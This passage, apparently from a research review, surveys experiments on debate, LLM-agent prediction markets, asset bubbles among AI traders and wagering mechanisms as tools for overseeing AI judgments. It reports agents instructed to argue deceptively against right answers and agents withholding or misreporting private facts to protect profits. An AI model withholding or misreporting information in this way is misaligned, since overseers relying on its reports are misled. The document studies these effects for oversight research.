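*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* comes closest to such a test. For example, someone who believes that supersonic airliners never existed might read a debate about US policy on supersonic aviation in the 1970s, then answer whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. If the debate corrected the underlying belief, they should get this related question right too. People were right on 58% of such related questions, about as often as on the debated ones. But there were few participants, and the plausible range of 49% to 67% includes the 50% expected from guessing, so they could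 still have been guessing. Claude Sonnet 4, which started with a true belief in half the cases and a false one in the other half, was right 51% of the time.

Debate can make a model's judgments more accurate but less coherent if a correction to one judgment doesn't carry over to related ones. Suppose a model gives a program a 40% chance of containing a security flaw and a 60% chance of containing none. A debate then raises its estimate for a flaw to 80%, which is closer to the truth. If a user later asks in a new session how likely the program is to be free of security flaws, the answer may still be 60%, and the two probabilities would add up to 140% instead of 100%. The debate had no need to cover the second question, so it didn't reveal the conflict.

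Researchers could test for this by asking models a set of linked questions like Andrews and Sarkar's, each in a separate session, before and after a debate, and comparing the guaranteed profits. They would need to include stronger models, because most of the evidence on discussion comes from models with 14 billion parameters or fewer and from GPT-4o-mini. The effect of discussion can vary greatly with model size. In Li and colleagues' tests, a discussion in which one model had to contradict the other lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by 12.9 points compared with answering alone, but lowered the 14-billion-parameter version's by only 1.7. The three pairings that benefited in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* were also the most capable of the five.

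## Experiments on markets made of AI agents

A market rewards AI agents for correcting one another, which a voting panel or a discussion-style debate doesn't do. But in most experiments the reward is play money. It determines how much an agent can bet later but doesn't train the model, so the agent pursues profit only because it is instructed to. Each market in the experiments below has just one question or one asset, so the results show whether stakes make prices more accurate, but not whether AI traders would notice inconsistent prices in two linked markets.

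### Copies of one model share its mistakes

In the main experiment by Begin and colleagues, every trader was a copy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from 2024. The copies differed only because the model's text is generated partly at random. They traded on questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and each question had one right and one wrong answer. Trading lasted three rounds per question, and agents carried their gains and losses through 50 questions.

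An agent spends a share of its money equal to the gap between its confidence in an answer and that answer's price. Suppose each agent has $100 and is 95% confident in its answer, which is typical of these agents. If the price starts at 50 cents, the first agent spends $45 and raises it to 68 cents. A second agent that agrees spends $27 and raises it to 76 cents. A third agent that is just as confident in the other answer can buy it at 24 cents, so it spends $71 and raises that answer's price to 63 cents. One dissenter can therefore reverse the market's answer after two agents have agreed, at least until the next agent trades.

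However, few agents dissented. The agents' errors had a correlation of about 0.70, and all ten were right together or wrong together far more often than independent agents would be. Markets of 5, 10, 20 and 40 agents were right on 66.0% to 69.6% of questions, while a single agent answering alone was right on 70.2%. Accurate traders are supposed to gain influence by winning money from the others, but copies of one model are about equally accurate.

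Begin and colleagues traced much of the correlation to preference training, which makes a model more likely to give the kind of answer that people or other models have preferred. They compared versions of Tulu 3, an open model family, saved before and after this training. The error correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the 70-billion-parameter model. Ten copies of the larger model were equivalent to 1.9 independent forecasters before the training and 1.3 after it. A third comparison, on a different model, showed an even larger increase, but that model was barely better than chance before the training.

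Preference training concentrates a model's answers on the ones it has learned to favour, so copies give the same answer more often. Accuracy can still improve, as it did for the larger Tulu model, which went from 67.9% right to 78.1% after the same training. A designer who went back to the earlier version to make the errors more independent would also get many more errors. The comparison covers only copies of one model, so it doesn't show whether preference training makes the errors of different models more alike.

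Making the model choose its words more randomly also lowers the correlation, but accuracy fell to 61.9% at the most random setting. Giving the ten agents different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without reducing accuracy. Models from different families had an error correlation of about 0.40, compared with 0.68 for copies of the same model. Even at 0.40, a market of any size is equivalent to at most 2.5 independent agents.

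Begin and colleagues also compared the market with a debate among ten agents. They instructed some agents to work out the right answer and then bet or argue against it.

| Honest agents | Malicious agents | Market accuracy | Discussion debate accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 67.6% | 74.0% |
| 5 | 5 | 59.2% | 67.3% |
| 2 | 8 | 58.8% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 9 | 59.6% | 44.0% |

When most agents were honest, debate did better than the market, although the two results overlap slightly within their margins of error (2.3 points for the debate and 5.2 for the market). A likely reason is that agents in a debate read one another's arguments, while traders see only a price. Reading those arguments does more harm when most of them are dishonest.

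With two honest and eight malicious agents, the market's accuracy rose from 55.2% to 77.2% when the malicious agents stopped betting against a right answer whose price was already above 65 cents. Begin and colleagues interpret this as deterrence, because overturning a high price is expensive. But their program forced the agents to stop, so the result doesn't show that a high price would make attackers give up on their own.

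These experiments mostly used models of 8 billion parameters, and none used a model above 70 billion. TruthfulQA may also exaggerate the correlation, since models trained on similar text are likely to have learned the same misconceptions. The error correlation of 0.70 is therefore a poor guide to how often today's strongest models would fail together on a task such as code review.

### Traders who must learn from one another's trades

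In the experiments by Galanis, three AI agents traded on whether a company's profits would exceed a target. Together they always had enough information to know the answer, but no agent had all of it. The answer depended on three yes-or-no facts, such as whether sales in a certain country had passed one million, and each fact was equally likely to be true or false. The agents knew the rule linking the facts to the answer, and they knew which agents had which facts. They took turns trading with an automated market maker, and each could trade one, two or three times.

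Galanis varied how much the traders had to infer from the price:

| Difficulty | The answer is yes if | The facts are | Facts each trader knows | Median probability on the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | at least two are true | true, true, true | 1 | almost 1 |
| Medium | all three are true | true, true, false | 1 | almost 1 |
| Hard | all three are true | true, true, true | 1 | 0.73 |
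| Very hard | exactly two are true | true, true, true | 2 | 0.5 |

In the medium version, the third trader knows that one fact is false, so it can set the price to zero without learning anything from the others. The hard version requires a chain of inferences. The first trader knows that its own fact is true and should move the price to 25 cents, because there is a 25% chance that the other two are also true. The second can infer from that price that the first fact is true and should raise the price to 50 cents. The third can then infer that both of the other facts are true and should raise it to $1.

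The very hard version is a form of an old puzzle in which people can see whether others' faces are dirty but not their own. Each trader knows only the other two traders' facts. The first trader knows that facts two and three are true, so the answer depends on fact one, and the right price is 50 cents. If facts two and three had both been false, the first trader would have set the price to zero, so everyone can now tell that at least one of them is true.

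The second trader knows facts one and three, which are true, and also arrives at 50 cents. If fact three had been false, the second trader could have inferred that fact two was true. It would then have known the answer and moved the price to zero or $1. If the third trader understands why the second left the price unchanged, it can infer that fact three is true. It already knows the other two facts, so it can conclude that all three are true and that the answer is no.

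In theory, rational traders should reach the truth in all four versions because all the securities used are separable, but the typical market in the very hard version did no better than a coin toss. These results come from 1,772 markets run in January 2026 with eight models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Galanis compares the pattern with experiments on people, who rarely reason more than two steps about what others know.

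In April 2026, Galanis ran another 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were then among the most capable models. They did better in the three easier versions, and in the medium one every market ended close to the right price. In the very hard version, they made fewer confident errors but found the answer no more often:

| Final price in the very hard version | January models | April models |
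|---|---|---|
| Within 10 cents of the right price | 18.7% | 16.7% |
| More than 90 cents from the right price | 30.3% | 10.4% |
| Between 40 and 60 cents | 37.6% | 66.0% |

Each trader would choose a price of 50 cents from its own two facts alone, so the April traders seem to have learned little from one another. Their markets resemble the one with the political analyst and the caucus-goer, in which everyone agrees on 50% although together they know the answer. A price near 50 cents still harms an overseer less than a confident error, because it shows that the question needs more work.

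The traders could have avoided the problem by telling each other what they knew. They could post public comments in half of the conditions, but these markets were no more accurate than those without comments. The agents' private justifications for their trades averaged 84 words, while their public comments averaged 40. Agents withheld or misreported their facts more often in the harder versions, where the others most needed them. Stakes can encourage this, because a trader who shares information too early gives away the profit from it.

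But protecting profits doesn't fully explain why the agents withheld information. A trader loses nothing by revealing what it knows in its last trade, yet the first and second traders were hardly more open then. Markets lasted 3, 6 or 9 rounds, and agents revealed more in rounds 3, 6 and 9 even when the market continued. Galanis takes this as evidence that they couldn't plan ahead. It also means designers can't count on AI traders to respond to incentives as economic theory predicts.

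### Bubbles in assets whose value the traders know

For the experiments in *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) gave each of 20 copies of a model 100 units of cash and four shares. Each share paid 0.4 or 1.0 per period with equal probability, an average of 0.7, while cash earned 5% interest. After 20 periods, the researchers bought back every share for 14. A share was therefore worth 0.7/0.05 = 14 throughout, and the traders' instructions included this calculation.

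Agents may not borrow or sell short. Suppose ten of them want to hold shares at a price of 20, and the other ten know that this is too much. The optimists have 1,000 in cash, enough to buy all 40 of the sceptics' shares for 800. The sceptics then have nothing left to sell, so they cannot push the price down. The optimists lose income by holding shares, because 20 in cash would earn 1.0 per period and a share pays only 0.7 on average. They come out ahead only if the price keeps rising and they sell before it falls.

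Some models produced large bubbles and others produced none. The price stayed almost exactly at 14 with DeepSeek V3 or Llama 3.3 70B, but was typically more than 10 units away from that with GPT-4o Mini or Llama 3.1 70B. Llama 3.3 is a later version of Llama 3.1, so even closely related models can behave very differently.

The agents kept notes on their plans, and Ouyang and Sui had another AI model score these notes from 0 to 1 for 20 kinds of reasoning. When the price was above 14, the score for knowingly riding a bubble was about 0.2 higher than at other times. Agents acknowledged that the share was overvalued but planned to sell it to a later buyer, as the rational traders do in Abreu and Brunnermeier's model of bubbles. Agents also worried somewhat more often about when others would sell.

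Batra and colleagues found in discussion debates that the reasons a model writes down don't always drive its choices. Here, an agent's notes did predict whether it would buy in the next period. Changing the agents' reasoning to see whether the price changes is a stronger test. Ouyang and Sui ran some markets with instructions that encouraged every agent to ride the bubble, and others with instructions that discouraged it. The prices, which appear to be averages, were 22.0 with encouragement, 15.4 with discouragement and 17.0 with the ordinary instructions.

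Their conclusion that AI traders behave much like people seems to contradict an earlier experiment. Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Trading*, used nearly the same market, with the same dividends, interest and final payment but 30 periods instead of 20. They concluded that AI traders price the share close to its value and shouldn't stand in for people in such experiments. They also ran 19 markets with human traders, which had far larger bubbles. The table gives the typical distance between the price and 14 (the square root of the average squared gap).

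| Traders | Henning and colleagues | Ouyang and Sui |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | 5.3 |
| Least accurate AI model | 5.1 (GPT-3.5) | 10.7 (Llama 3.1 70B) |
| People | 20.7 | not tested |

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because in both, every AI market stayed much closer to the right price than the human markets did. Ouyang and Sui mostly show that AI traders have the same kinds of bias as people, while Henning and colleagues show that the resulting bubbles are smaller than in human markets.

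The choice of models explains part of the remaining difference, but GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were in both studies and were several times less accurate in the second, so something in the design must matter too. Henning and colleagues repeatedly warned agents that shares bought above 14 could lose money at the end, and restricted the prices they could offer in each period, which may have slowed any bubble. They also ran only three markets per model, so chance may have played a role. Whatever the cause, a model that prices an asset correctly in one market may not do so in a slightly different one.

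The ban on short selling can't be the only obstacle either. In the markets that Henning and colleagues ran with Gemini 1.5 Pro, the price fell well below 14 before recovering. Any agent with cash could have bought cheap shares and held them to the end, but too few did.

Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, found bubbles in a market without any trading. Six agents forecast the next period's price of an asset that pays an average dividend of 3, with interest again at 5%, so the asset is worth 60. The forecasts themselves set the current price:

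price = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05

Agents earn more the closer their forecasts are to the actual price, and nothing if they miss by more than 7. Suppose five agents keep forecasting 90 and the sixth keeps forecasting the true value, 60. The average forecast is 85 and the price is about 84. The five miss by about 6 and earn a little, while the sixth misses by about 24 and earns nothing. As in De Long and colleagues' model, an agent whose reward depends on the next price has to predict the other agents' mistakes.

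Saxena and colleagues tested 15 models, each in markets made up of six copies of the same model. They counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300, five times the asset's value, for at least three periods. Four models, including OpenAI's o3 and the open-weight Qwen3-14B, formed bubbles in every run, and a fifth did so in 40% of runs. GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash kept the price at or very near the asset's value of 60. The other seven formed no bubbles, but most of their agents made biased forecasts.

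More reasoning didn't always prevent bubbles. Qwen3-14B agents formed bubbles when they reasoned before answering, but not when the researchers switched reasoning off. Saxena and colleagues suggest that bubbles require a model capable enough to extrapolate an accelerating trend but not to settle on the asset's true value.

Mixing models made the outcome unpredictable. Saxena and colleagues ran a market of six different models 50 times. Only two of the models formed bubbles on their own, but about half the mixed runs produced one, sometimes after a long calm period. This complicates the advice to mix model families. Different models help in question-answering because they make different mistakes, but when agents earn money by predicting one another, a few that follow trends can draw in the rest.

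Saxena and colleagues placed a single accurate model among five copies of Qwen3-14B. Gemini 3 Flash first forecast 60, then began predicting what the others would forecast. It sharpened the price swings and earned an average of 536 points per period, compared with 388 for the Qwen agents. GPT-5 Mini also abandoned 60 but followed the trend more cautiously. It dampened the swings and earned only 320 points, compared with 406 for the Qwen agents around it. The model that amplified the error therefore earned more than the one that restrained it, much as investors rewarded Soros's fund and abandoned Tiger during the technology bubble.

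### Arguments and wagers that improved predictions

Two other designs have produced more encouraging results. Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, tested a version of Evan Hubinger's proposal for AI safety via market making in which an AI model replaces the human. One copy of a model states a probability and its reasons, and a second copy, the trader, argues for changing that probability. They repeat this until the first copy's last three answers are within 20 percentage points of each other or it has given ten answers.

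The gains depended heavily on the model. Across five tests of factual, moral and common-sense judgment, Qwen3 models improved by an average of 6 to 10 points per test. Qwen3-8B gained the most consistently, with 11 to 18 points. The GPT models gained less than 3 points on average and lost a point on one test, while GPT-OSS-120B got slightly worse on four of the five.

Gho and colleagues compared each final answer only with the same model's first answer, so the improvement could have come from the trader's arguments or from more time to think. Batra and colleagues' control condition was designed to separate these two explanations. The trader also stakes nothing and has no lasting reward, so the procedure is closer to repeated criticism than to a market. Gho and colleagues report that it was up to 8% more accurate than debate. But in the later trading experiment, which involved several of the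 same researchers, discussion beat the market when most agents were honest, so the advantage doesn't seem to extend to every design called a market.

Stakes play a larger part in the mechanism that Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, propose. Each model reports its probabilities and wagers an amount of its choice. The wagers serve as weights when the mechanism averages the probabilities. Once the answer is known, a model that wagered w receives

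w(s − b − c·w)

Here s is the score of the model's own prediction, b is a baseline that depends only on the other models' predictions and wagers, and c is a constant that sets how fast the penalty grows with the size of the wager. A negative result is a loss. Since a model can't influence b, it does best to report its actual probability estimates. Its best wager is the expected value of s − b, divided by 2c.

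Suppose c is 0.5. A model that expects to beat the baseline by 0.3 should wager 0.3, and one that expects to beat it by 0.1 should wager 0.1. If the first gives "yes" a 90% chance and the second gives it 50%, the combined forecast is 80%. A model that expects to do worse than the baseline should wager nothing. Under an older mechanism without the last term, a model did best by wagering either nothing or the maximum, so its wager gave little information about how large its advantage was.

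The models in this experiment, unlike those in the trading experiments, learned from their payouts. Each had a small network that took the model's internal state as input and learned how much to wager on each question. Luo and colleagues tested the mechanism on four sets of exam-style questions and one set of forecasts. In some tests, the models had different strengths or saw different private information.

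The wagers only matched the accuracy of systems in which a central program learns how much weight to give each model, or which model should answer. Their advantage is that the designer doesn't need access to the models' internal states or private information. This could matter if the models belong to different companies, which might otherwise exaggerate their confidence to gain influence.

Like a market of Kelly bettors, this mechanism can't help when all the models give the same wrong probability, and its payouts require known answers. A model that has learned to predict its own accuracy on medical exam questions may not predict it well when judging a research agent's conclusions.
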